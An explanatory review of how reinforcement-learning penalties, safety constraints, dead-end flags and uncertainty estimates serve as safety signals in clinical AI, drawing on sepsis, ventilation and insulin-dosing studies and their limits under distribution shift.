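# Reinforcement-learning penalties and uncertainty estimates as safety signals in clinical AI

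## What a safety signal in clinical AI must do

Clinical AI systems use a patient's data to suggest a diagnosis, estimate a risk or recommend a treatment. Some also give a safety signal, which is a number or flag produced with the recommendation to show when acting on it could harm the patient. Developers build such signals in two main ways. They can train the system with a penalty term, which subtracts points for actions that look dangerous or unfamiliar so that the finished system recommends them less often. Or they can have the system estimate, for each patient, how far off its answer may be. A penalty acts mostly during training and the clinician may never see it, while an uncertainty estimate can appear on the screen next to the recommendation.

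Few of these systems are in routine use, at least in intensive care, where much of the research takes place. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review of 1,263 studies, found that 74% were at an early stage of development and only 25 (2%) had reached clinical integration. As a result, most of what researchers know about the signals comes from stored data.

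### Prediction models and treatment policies

A prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has a condition now (a diagnosis) or will have a particular outcome later (a prognosis). *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one, built with data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Once a day, the model uses 91 items from the record of a patient on a general ward, such as laboratory tests and transfusions, to estimate the probability that the patient will die in hospital within two weeks, and the doctor decides how to respond.

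Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system to choose a sequence of actions that earns the highest total reward, so its output is a recommendation. One use is in treating septic shock, in which an infection drives blood pressure so low that organs begin to fail. Doctors give norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin, but nobody is sure when to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained an RL system on the records of 3,608 patients with septic shock at five California hospitals, and divided each stay into one-hour steps for up to five days.

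The state is the information the system uses at each step. In this study, it consists of 14 measurements that change by the hour, including vital signs and laboratory results, along with fixed facts such as age and weight. The action is a choice between starting vasopressin and not starting it. The reward is a score for the outcome, and in this study it combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ-failure score and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a clinicians' guide that uses this study as its example, gives two of the values, −20 points for a death and +1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. Value is the total reward expected from a given point onward if the system follows the policy, with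 later rewards counting slightly less. In this study, each hour of delay reduces the weight by 1%, so a death five days ahead subtracts about 6 points instead of 20.

A high value is thus a high expected score on a scale that the designers chose, and it does not show that the treatment is safe. Murray and colleagues warn that small hourly rewards can add up over a long stay and outweigh the penalty for death. They also note that the state omits information such as whether a patient has had the right antibiotic, so two patients with the same readings get the same recommendation even if only one has had it.

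Prediction and recommendation also need different evidence. In *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of AI for heart pumps, Li, Li and Li (2026) note that a model can predict the outcome accurately and still be useless or harmful at the bedside. It may depend on information that arrives after the decision, or it may recommend an action that doctors rarely took for similar patients.

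### Why medical RL learns from old records

An RL system can learn a board game by trial and error, but in a hospital this would mean giving patients treatments to see what happens. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules this out as impractical because of the risks and the ethics. Medical RL is therefore nearly always offline, meaning the system learns only from past records. Some low-risk uses are exceptions. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, observes that a phone app can randomise its messages in a way that would be unethical for a dangerous drug. A few policies have also been used on patients after being trained elsewhere. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, researchers trained an insulin policy on a simulated patient model and then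 tried it on 16 people with diabetes. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. However, the trial had no comparison group, and 16 patients are far too few to reveal a rare harm.

Offline learning lacks evidence where a safety signal would be most useful. In the outside hospitals where Kalimouttou and colleagues checked their vasopressin rule, the rule recommended the drug for 87% of patients, but doctors gave it to 31%. At least 56 of every 100 patients therefore had no recorded outcome under the recommended treatment, and the researchers had to infer it from other patients. Patients whose care matched the rule did have lower odds of dying (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). But doctors treat the sickest patients differently, for reasons the record only partly captures, and this can distort the comparison, a problem called confounding.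 A randomised trial avoids most of it, and one now addresses nearly the same question. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial describes hospitals starting vasopressin when the dose of the other drugs is either low or high.

The gap is widest for an unsupported action, a treatment so rare among similar patients that the records cannot show its effect. A few lucky outcomes can give such an action a very high value. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a policy that recommends high ventilator pressures, which can injure the lungs, because patients on high pressures happened to survive more often in a narrow and biased set of records.

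### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 60%. If that figure is right, four in ten such patients will not have the disease, and training on more records of the same kind would not help the model identify them. This variation in outcomes is called aleatoric uncertainty. The 60% figure may also be wrong because the model has seen too few patients like this one. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more relevant data could reduce it.

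Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, illustrated the second kind with a public heart-disease data set. They resampled the data 1,000 times, trained a simple model on each sample, and measured how much the predictions for two patients varied. The average predicted risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. A doctor would therefore have reason to gather more information about the patient with the larger standard deviation before acting on the prediction.

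The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss looks random, but someone who knew the coin's exact motion could predict it better than chance. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring another feature can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. In medicine, that feature could be the result of an extra test. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more ideas than two terms can cover.

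*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not due to chance remains no matter how much more data is collected from the same source, while a single observation obtained in a different way removes it. This matters for treatment policies because hospital records come close to this case. If doctors never give a drug to a certain kind of patient, another million records of the same practice leave its effect on those patients unknown, and only a change of practice or a trial would begin to show it.

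Neither kind of uncertainty measures harm. A model's uncertainty can be high when it chooses between two antibiotics that would both cure the patient, and low when it recommends a fatal dose.

Calibration is another separate property. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration error measures the size of any mismatch. Calibration applies to groups, so it doesn't show which of the patients given a 20% chance of an event will have it.

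### How the data change

A model is used on patients who differ from those in its training data. This difference is called distribution shift, and it takes several forms, which often occur together.

The patient mix can change. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that among patients under 65, the younger the patients were, the more their data differed from the rest. They found no significant difference between men and women. Models from academic hospitals carried over to community hospitals, but models from community hospitals did not carry over to academic ones. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that the patient mix changed so much during the COVID-19 pandemic that a widely used sepsis alarm had to be taken out of service.

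A new scanner, a software update or a different way of taking the image can also alter a model's input, even when the patients are the same. Not every change does damage. When two of the Toronto hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects injury to the heart, Subasri and colleagues detected no resulting shift.

Clinical practice mattered more in that study. One hospital began ordering two other blood tests, one for heart strain and one for clotting, less often, and the model became worse at predicting which patients with respiratory disease would die. Its score fell by 0.12 on the usual scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

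Outcome rates can change even when patients' recorded characteristics look the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination that would badly overestimate the risk of death once most people were vaccinated.

RL also causes a distribution shift of its own. Zhao points out that a policy changes what happens to patients, and therefore the states it later encounters. A rule that starts vasopressin in 87% of patients would soon be applied to many people who had received the drug early, a group poorly represented in records where 31% received it at all. The further a policy departs from past practice, the less evidence past records provide about how well it will work.

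### Four tests

Before relying on a safety signal, a clinician needs to know whether it ranks dangerous cases above safe ones, whether its number has a known meaning, whether it still works when the data differ from the training data, and whether it changes what anyone does.

Researchers most often measure how well a signal ranks cases by risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of 34 systematic reviews, found that reports relied mainly on ranking scores, which ran from about 0.54 to 0.99 for prognosis and early-warning models, and seldom dealt with calibration. A signal can be well calibrated without ranking cases at all, or rank them well while being badly calibrated. If 2% of recommendations are harmful, a signal that assigns a 2% risk to every recommendation is perfectly calibrated overall but can't distinguish between them. Doubling every risk estimate from a good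 signal preserves the ranking but makes each estimate wrong. Ranking is enough to decide whose case to review first, but deciding whether a risk is worth taking requires a number that clinicians can check against outcomes, which they can't do with a 5-point penalty in a reward function.

Results from the hospital where a model was trained cannot show whether its safety signal will still work on different data. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, wants developers to prove that a model either stays accurate on unfamiliar data or shows uncertainty that rises with the degree of change. For example, Kompa and colleagues say that a program that locates organs on a scan should report high uncertainty for a patient whose organs are mirror-reversed. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models do this.

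A safety signal must also lead to action, but Zhao complains that many studies quantify uncertainty without specifying what should follow from it. High uncertainty could lead the system to withhold a recommendation, request another laboratory test, rule out some treatments or call a senior doctor. A penalty leads to action in one sense, since it changes the recommendation, but it gives the person at the bedside nothing to act on. A displayed warning, by contrast, works only if staff respond to it, and they stop responding when they see too many false warnings.

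### A worked example

Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are harmful. A signal catches 16 of the harmful ones (80%) and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 safe ones (10%). Staff see 114 alarms, about one in seven of them justified. Now suppose a shift in the data halves the catch rate but doesn't change the number of harmful recommendations or the false-alarm rate.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
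|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Harmful, missed | 4 | 12 |
| Safe, flagged | 98 | 98 |
| Total alarms | 114 | 106 |

The signal now misses three times as many harmful recommendations, but the ward hears 106 alarms instead of 114. Chance would move the total by nine or ten from one batch of 1,000 recommendations to the next, so a drop of eight would go unnoticed. Even a signal that flagged a tenth of recommendations at random would raise about 100 alarms. If the shift also raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 11%, the total would rise to about 116, and the signal might seem to be catching more harm than before.

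Counting harms instead of alarms would expose the failure, but harms are hard to count. Subasri and colleagues monitored changes in the pattern of their model's predictions because outcomes such as death are recorded too late to guide updates. *TRIAGE* recommends similar indirect measures, with periodic checks against real outcomes, and cautions that a stable overall figure can hide a decline in a vulnerable group. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check, because a doctor who changes the treatment in response to an alarm never learns whether the original recommendation would have done harm. To find the cases the alarm missed, a hospital would have to review recommendations that raised no alarm. A random sample of 100 would contain, on average, fewer than one harmful recommendation before the shift and between one and two after it.

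## Penalties for dangerous treatment in the reward

The simplest way to steer a policy away from a dangerous treatment is to penalize that treatment in the reward. Researchers have tried this on the AI Clinician, an RL system for sepsis that recommends doses of intravenous fluid, which restores blood volume, and of vasopressors, such as norepinephrine and vasopressin.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* in 2018. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals.

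The records cover up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, in four-hour steps, with 48 items of information at each step. A clustering program sorted these snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients. Each group is one state, so everyone in it gets the same recommendation. The 25 possible actions combine five fluid levels with five vasopressor levels. For each, the lowest level is none, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave.

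The reward is +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The score doesn't change during treatment, so a harmful dose lowers it only if the harm shows up as extra deaths. The researchers dropped any step from one state to another that appeared fewer than five times in the records, which limits the system to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. A harmful treatment can still pass this filter if enough doctors gave it.

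According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), an account by two of the researchers, a safety engineer identified a hazard in the system, which had no fixed rule to stop it from making obviously dangerous choices. It was like a self-driving car with nothing to keep it from reversing into a wall.

### Four rules and a 30-point penalty

Doctors do not agree on the right dose for a patient with sepsis, so *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses expert opinion and earlier research to set rules for extreme doses that nearly everyone would call wrong. The rules define one kind of underdose and one kind of overdose for each treatment. They use mean arterial pressure, which is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and central venous pressure, which is measured near the heart and is a rough guide to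 how full the circulation is. Both are in mm Hg.

| Hazard | Patient | Unsafe choice | Times this patient appeared | Clinicians made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure left untreated | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
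| Too little fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres already accumulated | More than 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Of the 984,269 decision points in the data, clinicians made at least one of the unsafe choices at 21,489, and the original AI Clinician did so at 20,079. The AI did better on three of the four hazards. On the remaining one, the third, there were only 661 cases to compare, and the difference was not statistically significant.

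The team then subtracted 30 from the reward for every decision in the training data that broke a rule, and retrained the system. They chose 30 by trial and error. The retrained system made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

Most of that 12% reduction did not come from the penalty. The retrained system made 2,560 fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians, but the original AI Clinician had already avoided 1,410 of those. The penalty removed the other 1,150, about 6% of the original system's unsafe choices. Some of the remaining 94% may have persisted because the estimated benefit of the treatment exceeded 30 points. Averaging across patients could also dilute the penalty if the retrained system groups them as the original did. If one patient in five in a group has an arterial pressure below 55, the average penalty for leaving the whole group untreated is 6 points instead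 of 30.

It is also unclear how much harm the 1,150 represent. Festor and colleagues found that patients whom clinicians had "unsafely" left with low blood pressure tended to be less ill in other respects, with lower organ-failure scores and less lactate in the blood. Their doctors may have decided that the low pressure was tolerable. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need an unusually high blood pressure, and some dying patients probably stayed in the data despite efforts to exclude them. The study counted how often each policy broke four rules but did not measure whether patients fared worse after a flagged decision, so the number of patients harmed could be much smaller.

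The researchers concluded that making the policy safer had reduced its performance only slightly, since its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Some fall was inevitable because the new reward subtracts points. But if 100 still means certain survival, 99.5 is hard to believe for an illness that killed 19% of the original Boston patients within 90 days, and such an inflated estimate is a weak basis for judging how much the penalty reduced performance.

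### Abrupt changes of dose

A recommendation can be reasonable on its own but dangerous given the previous one. Norepinephrine's concentration in the body halves within seconds or minutes, so a sudden cut in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can send it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors therefore change the dose gradually.

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, checked whether a learned policy recommended sudden large changes in vasopressor dose. They trained a deep RL system on MIMIC-III with a grid of 25 actions. The reward was 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments during treatment for organ failure and lactate. They then looked for the largest change the grid allows in a single step, between no vasopressor and 0.786 µg/kg/min. Of 2,160 test patients, 57 (2.6%) had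 received such a change from their doctors, while the learned policy recommended one for 756 (35%).

The team included the change from the previous dose in the state, because a policy that ignores the last dose can't learn to stay near it. They also added a penalty to the training loss whenever the recommended dose differed from the previous one by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min. This penalty is in the loss rather than the reward, but it serves the same purpose.

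After retraining, 170 patients (7.9%) would have had the jump, down from 756 but still three times the clinicians' figure. The estimated value was 7.16 for the clinicians' treatment, 10.9 for the first learned policy and 8.07 for the safer, penalised one, which therefore kept only about a quarter of the estimated gain over the clinicians. The lost three quarters may not have been a real gain, since it was estimated from the same old records.

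The threshold also lets a patient go from the lowest nonzero vasopressor dose on the grid, 0.04, to the top dose, 0.786, in one step without any penalty, because the change of 0.746 is just under the limit. The effect on the body would be almost the same as starting from zero.

### What a penalty is worth

If a patient's chance of survival is *p*, the AI Clinician's expected reward is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100, so each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points. A penalty below 20 therefore won't stop the system from recommending an action estimated to raise survival by 10 percentage points. The 30-point penalty that Festor and colleagues chose is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival.

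Discounting slightly increases the weight of an immediate penalty relative to the outcome. The AI Clinician reduces the weight of later rewards by 1% per step, so with the outcome 18 steps (72 hours) away, the 20-point gain shrinks to about 17, while a penalty for the present action is not reduced.

However, the comparison uses estimated survival, which can be wrong. Suppose a treatment has no effect on patients who have an 80% chance of survival. If the records contain five patients who received it, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five survived (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A system that simply averaged their outcomes would then estimate survival at 100%, a gain of 20 percentage points, or 40 reward points. That gain exceeds a 30-point penalty by 10 points, so the system would recommend a useless treatment that its designers had marked as dangerous. Five cases would have been enough to pass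 the AI Clinician's filter for rare choices.

Raising the penalty helps until it begins to distort the rest of the policy. The system incurs a penalty at every step where it breaks a rule, so penalties add up. Seven 30-point penalties total 210, which is more than the 200-point difference between survival (+100) and death (−100). A patient who survived after seven such steps would score −110, lower than one who died straight away with no penalties. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh errors in the value estimates and small enough to leave death as the worst outcome, and nothing guarantees that such a number exists. Shortening the steps from four hours to two could also double the number of penalties for the same day of treatment.

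### Forbidding an action outright

A high enough value estimate can outweigh a penalty of any size. For this reason, Zhao argues that firm clinical exclusions should not exist only as large negative rewards. The alternative is to remove a forbidden action from the list before the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value. The policy then cannot choose the forbidden action, even if its estimate is inflated. Tao, Qin and colleagues, for example, include explicit rules as constraints in Delphi, a treatment-planning system that also learns from data.

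Deletion suits rules without exceptions, which are rarer in medicine than one might expect. A ban based on the second rule in the table would rule out high doses of vasopressor even for patients with bleeding around the brain who need high blood pressure, whereas a penalty could be outweighed if the records showed a clear enough benefit. A ban also depends on correct data, since a faulty pressure reading could wrongly impose or lift it. Bans make most sense for dangers where a doctor would want no evidence from old records to change the answer. A safety constraint, which limits expected harm across patients, is less rigid, but it can still permit a rare disaster if the average harm stays low.

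Neither method necessarily gives the clinician a warning. The retrained AI Clinician still recommends one of 25 dose combinations, and a dose that breaks a rule because its estimated benefit exceeded 30 points looks like any other. A hospital could easily add a warning by having software check each recommendation against the four rules, which use measurements already in the record. This check would catch all 18,929 unsafe choices that remained after retraining, because the researchers identified them with the same rules.

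### Medical dead-ends

A rule check can detect only the dangers that someone has written down. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to learn the danger from patients' outcomes and show it to the clinician as a separate value. They strictly define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, but their flags mark states where death looks likely enough to deserve attention.

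The method trains two value functions on the same records. The first uses a reward of −1 for death, and the second uses a reward of +1 for recovery, meaning discharge from intensive care. All other events get a reward of 0, and outcomes count in full however late they occur. If the training were perfect, the first value with its sign reversed would be the lowest possible chance of death after a given treatment, and the second would be the highest possible chance of recovery, each assuming the best choices from then on.

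Training works backwards through each patient's stay. A treatment that immediately precedes death receives a value near −1. The treatment before it takes the value of the best option available at the next step. If one of those options led similar patients to recovery, the earlier treatment's value stays near 0. If every option led to death, the earlier treatment also receives a value near −1. Repeating this over thousands of patients separates states where recovery is still possible from states where every option leads to death.

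The first value also limits how often a policy may choose a treatment. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of leading to a dead-end, a 10% chance of killing the patient immediately, and a further 5% chance of the patient dying later despite the best care. These add up to 65%, so the value is −0.65. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is secure, in their sense, if it chooses the treatment no more often than 1 plus that value, here 35% of the time. This limit is stricter than security requires, which is that the policy choose the treatment no more than 40% of the time, the chance of avoiding both a dead-end and immediate death.

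The proof assumes exact values, but in practice they are estimated from limited data, and deep RL tends to overestimate them. With a penalised reward, overestimation can make a dangerous treatment seem worth the penalty. In this method, it moves the first value towards 0, so the system underestimates the danger and misses more cases.

### What the flags found

The team applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, using 44 measurements, four-hour steps and the same kind of 25-action grid. They report results for 2,942 patients held out of training, 282 of whom died.

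The researchers judged a patient's state by the median value across the 25 treatments, because the highest value is the most likely to be too high by chance. They raised a red flag when the death value fell to −0.25 or the recovery value fell to 0.75, depending on which network they used. A looser yellow flag used −0.15 and 0.85. A red flag on the death value means that the middle-ranked treatment carries an estimated risk of death of at least 25%. That risk is serious, but it doesn't mean death is unavoidable, and the researchers caution against reading even a red flag as a literal dead-end.

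Red flags that lasted more than eight hours were quite specific. They occurred in 32.6% of patients who died and 0.5% of survivors. In the test group, that is about 92 patients who died and 13 who lived, so roughly seven in eight patients with a lasting red flag died. However, about 190 of the 282 patients who died had no lasting red flag. Early warnings were even less common. Twenty-four hours before death, the system put a red flag on just over 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and 89% of those who died had no flag at all in their first eight hours.

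The first flag of either colour was much weaker evidence. The researchers examined the 151 test patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first flag and 16 hours after it, of whom 77 survived. Survivors and non-survivors looked alike until the flag and then diverged. The values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatments they gave scored well below the best five of the 25 options.

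Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients into dead-ends. Confounding is another possible explanation, since doctors give more of both drugs to patients who are getting worse. This is less likely because the two groups were similar before the flag, but doctors may have seen signs of decline that the 44 measurements didn't include. The method had not been tried on another hospital's records when the study appeared.

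The flag may also partly predict the decision to stop treatment. The study's definition of death includes cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop, and one patient's notes discuss a move to comfort care. If staff treated a red flag as proof that a patient was beyond help, they might stop treatment earlier, and the death would seem to confirm the flag. The researchers say that nobody should withhold treatment based on the flags alone.

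*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning* extends the reward penalty to drugs that can damage the kidneys. Some antibiotics that patients need for sepsis carry this risk, so withholding them can also harm the patient.

The 2026 paper describes a system that predicts the risk of eight outcomes for each drug, including death, dialysis and septic shock, and keeps separate values for benefit and safety. It warns the clinician when a patient's state crosses a safety threshold and advises against drugs with high estimated risk. Its ranking scores were 0.852 for death in intensive care, 0.923 for dialysis and 0.843 for septic shock. The advice implies that a patient heading for dialysis would avoid it on a different antibiotic, but these scores, though high, don't show that. Separate values do at least let a doctor see that a drug is both effective and hard on the kidneys, whereas a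 single reward would combine the two.

### Hazards nobody listed

If the reward omits a danger, the policy is not penalised for it unless the danger affects something the reward does count. Zhao notes that a policy can exploit such omissions and still be mathematically optimal. The jumps in vasopressor dose are an example, because Jia and colleagues did not penalise them when training their first policy.

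Festor and colleagues name several dangers that their four rules leave out, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. The rules also don't cover abrupt dose changes, so a policy could satisfy all four and still take a patient from no vasopressor to the highest dose in one step. Penalties can also make a policy favour treatments that no rule checks. After retraining, the AI Clinician recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because it was penalised for leaving low blood pressure untreated, and Festor and colleagues did not establish whether those extra doses would help.

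The dead-end method learns which treatments are dangerous from patient outcomes, so developers don't have to list those treatments in advance. If rapid fluid kills patients with heart failure, those deaths can lower the treatment's value without a written rule. Developers do still have to specify the outcomes. The 2021 system counts a patient who leaves intensive care alive but dependent on dialysis as a recovery, which is why the kidney-drug system predicts eight outcomes.

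A system that learns from deaths also needs the dangerous treatment to appear in the records, and doctors avoid the dangers they know best. In the study by Jia and colleagues, doctors had given few patients the largest jump in dose. With so few examples, the system may never detect the risk, even though a doctor could have written the rule in a sentence.

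## Safety constraints on patients not seen in training

Festor and colleagues chose their 30-point penalty by trial and error. In constrained RL, designers instead set a limit on expected harm, and the training procedure finds the penalty needed to meet it. Much of the medical research on this method concerns insulin dosing, because simulators of diabetic patients let a system learn by trial and error without risk to anyone. Researchers can also use a simulator to test whether the system is still safe with a new patient.

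### A penalty that adjusts itself

The formal framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds two things to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary RL: a cost, which scores the harm at each step, and a budget *d*. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward under the policy and J_C(π) is the expected total cost.

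Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues (2026) trained an insulin controller this way in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*. In type 1 diabetes the body makes almost no insulin, so patients have to take it. One of the controller's costs is 1 for each minute that blood glucose is below 90 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is 0.05, so the simulated patient may spend up to 5% of the time below 90. Doctors usually call glucose low below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), so the limit includes a buffer.

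The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a penalty. The system maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the number of reward points that one unit of cost takes away. After each simulated episode, the training procedure adds to λ a multiple of the overshoot, which is the observed cost minus *d*, and never lets λ fall below zero. Suppose the multiple is 10. An episode with 15% of the time below 90 overshoots the tolerance by 0.10, so λ rises by 1 and low glucose becomes more expensive in the next episode. An episode with 3% undershoots by 0.02, so λ falls by 0.2. If training settles down, λ ends up just large enough to keep the average cost within the budget.

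Adjusting the penalty weight λ during training takes some of the guesswork out of choosing it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a high final λ means the policy gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost. But the final λ describes the training population as a whole, and it stops changing when training ends. The penalty therefore does not rise if the next patient responds more strongly to insulin.

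### Rare severe events within an average limit

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. The multiplier responds only to the average, so it does not distinguish this policy from one with a cost of 10 in every episode.

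With insulin, too, a 5% limit on patients' average time with glucose below 90 mg/dL would allow 10 of every 100 patients to spend 40% of their time there, provided the other 90 never did. Because the limit counts only whether glucose is below 90, it also treats a minute at 88 the same as a minute at 40, a level that can cause a seizure. Baldisseri and colleagues partly compensate for this by penalising readings below 70 more heavily in the reward.

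Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that steer a simulated robot past hazards. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, which is a more basic failure. The clearest case of an acceptable average hiding much worse episodes was constrained policy optimization (CPO), whose average cost of 19 was within the budget of 25 while its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

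Stricter constraints helped in some simulated running tasks, where a policy could often be both fast and safe. They did not help on a course dense with hazards, where the policies stopped doing the task before their worst episodes met the safety limit. Insulin dosing could resemble either case, depending on how often a dose that controls high glucose also risks causing low glucose. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the whole distribution of safety costs during training, so that the system can react to rare disasters that don't show up in the average.

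### One training patient and nine new ones

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether safety learned on one patient carries over to others. They built a simulator on the UVA/Padova model, a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. The simulator has 30 virtual patients, split equally among children, adolescents and adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 diabetes (in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly) with or without a pump.

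Every five minutes, the system receives 14 inputs, including the glucose reading, its trend, the insulin still active and the time of the next meal. It then recommends an insulin dose and an amount to eat. The inputs don't include how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs food.

The cost rises as glucose leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and rises faster for lows. The researchers set the limit at 100, which is hard to interpret clinically. Under their formula, a steady glucose of 50 mg/dL has a cost of about 1.2 per five-minute step. If the limit applies to the total for a one-day training episode, a policy could meet it while leaving a patient at 50 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, for about seven hours a day.

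Kwon and colleagues judged the policies by clinical measures instead. Time in range is the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180. The risk index summarises the danger from high and low glucose, and a lower score is better. Their results show how much glucose control deteriorated on new patients, but don't directly show whether the expected cost exceeded 100.

The team trained eight algorithms on patient 1 in each age group for each type of diabetes, using one-day episodes. They then tested the policies on patients 2 to 10 for seven simulated days. Five of the algorithms apply the cost limit by adjusting a multiplier. The other three use different methods, such as CPO, which restricts each change to the policy so that the estimated cost stays within the limit.

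| Algorithm | Adjusts a multiplier | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | No | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CRPO | No | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | No | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| CUP | Yes | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | Yes | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PPO-Lag | Yes | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
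| RCPO | Yes | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | Yes | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on new patients. CPO lost 10.6 points, which is about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. The losses were similar with and without a multiplier, so the way an algorithm enforces the limit doesn't seem to be the main problem. PCPO did no worse on new patients, but only because it had already failed in training.

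Training on a single patient makes the shift severe by design. The virtual children weigh between 24 and 46 kg, and each children's policy learned from only one of them. Kwon and colleagues argue that data on individual patients are scarce in practice, but a developer with a simulator would normally train on more patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), for instance, describes a simulated trial in which 30 virtual patients were split into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. Kwon and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with more training patients, so it is unknown how much of the 10-point loss would remain.

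### A shield that forecasts glucose

The team then added a shield, software that checks a trained policy's recommendations at the time of use. The policy assigns a probability to each combination of insulin dose and meal size. The shield takes the most probable doses, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each combination. If the lowest forecast is under 80, or the highest is over a threshold set somewhat below 180, the shield lowers that combination's probability.

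The forecaster, BA-NODE, is a neural network that has learned a set of basic glucose curves. It combines them using weights fitted to the patient's recent records, so it can adapt to a patient without retraining. Until it has some of these records, only fixed rules apply.

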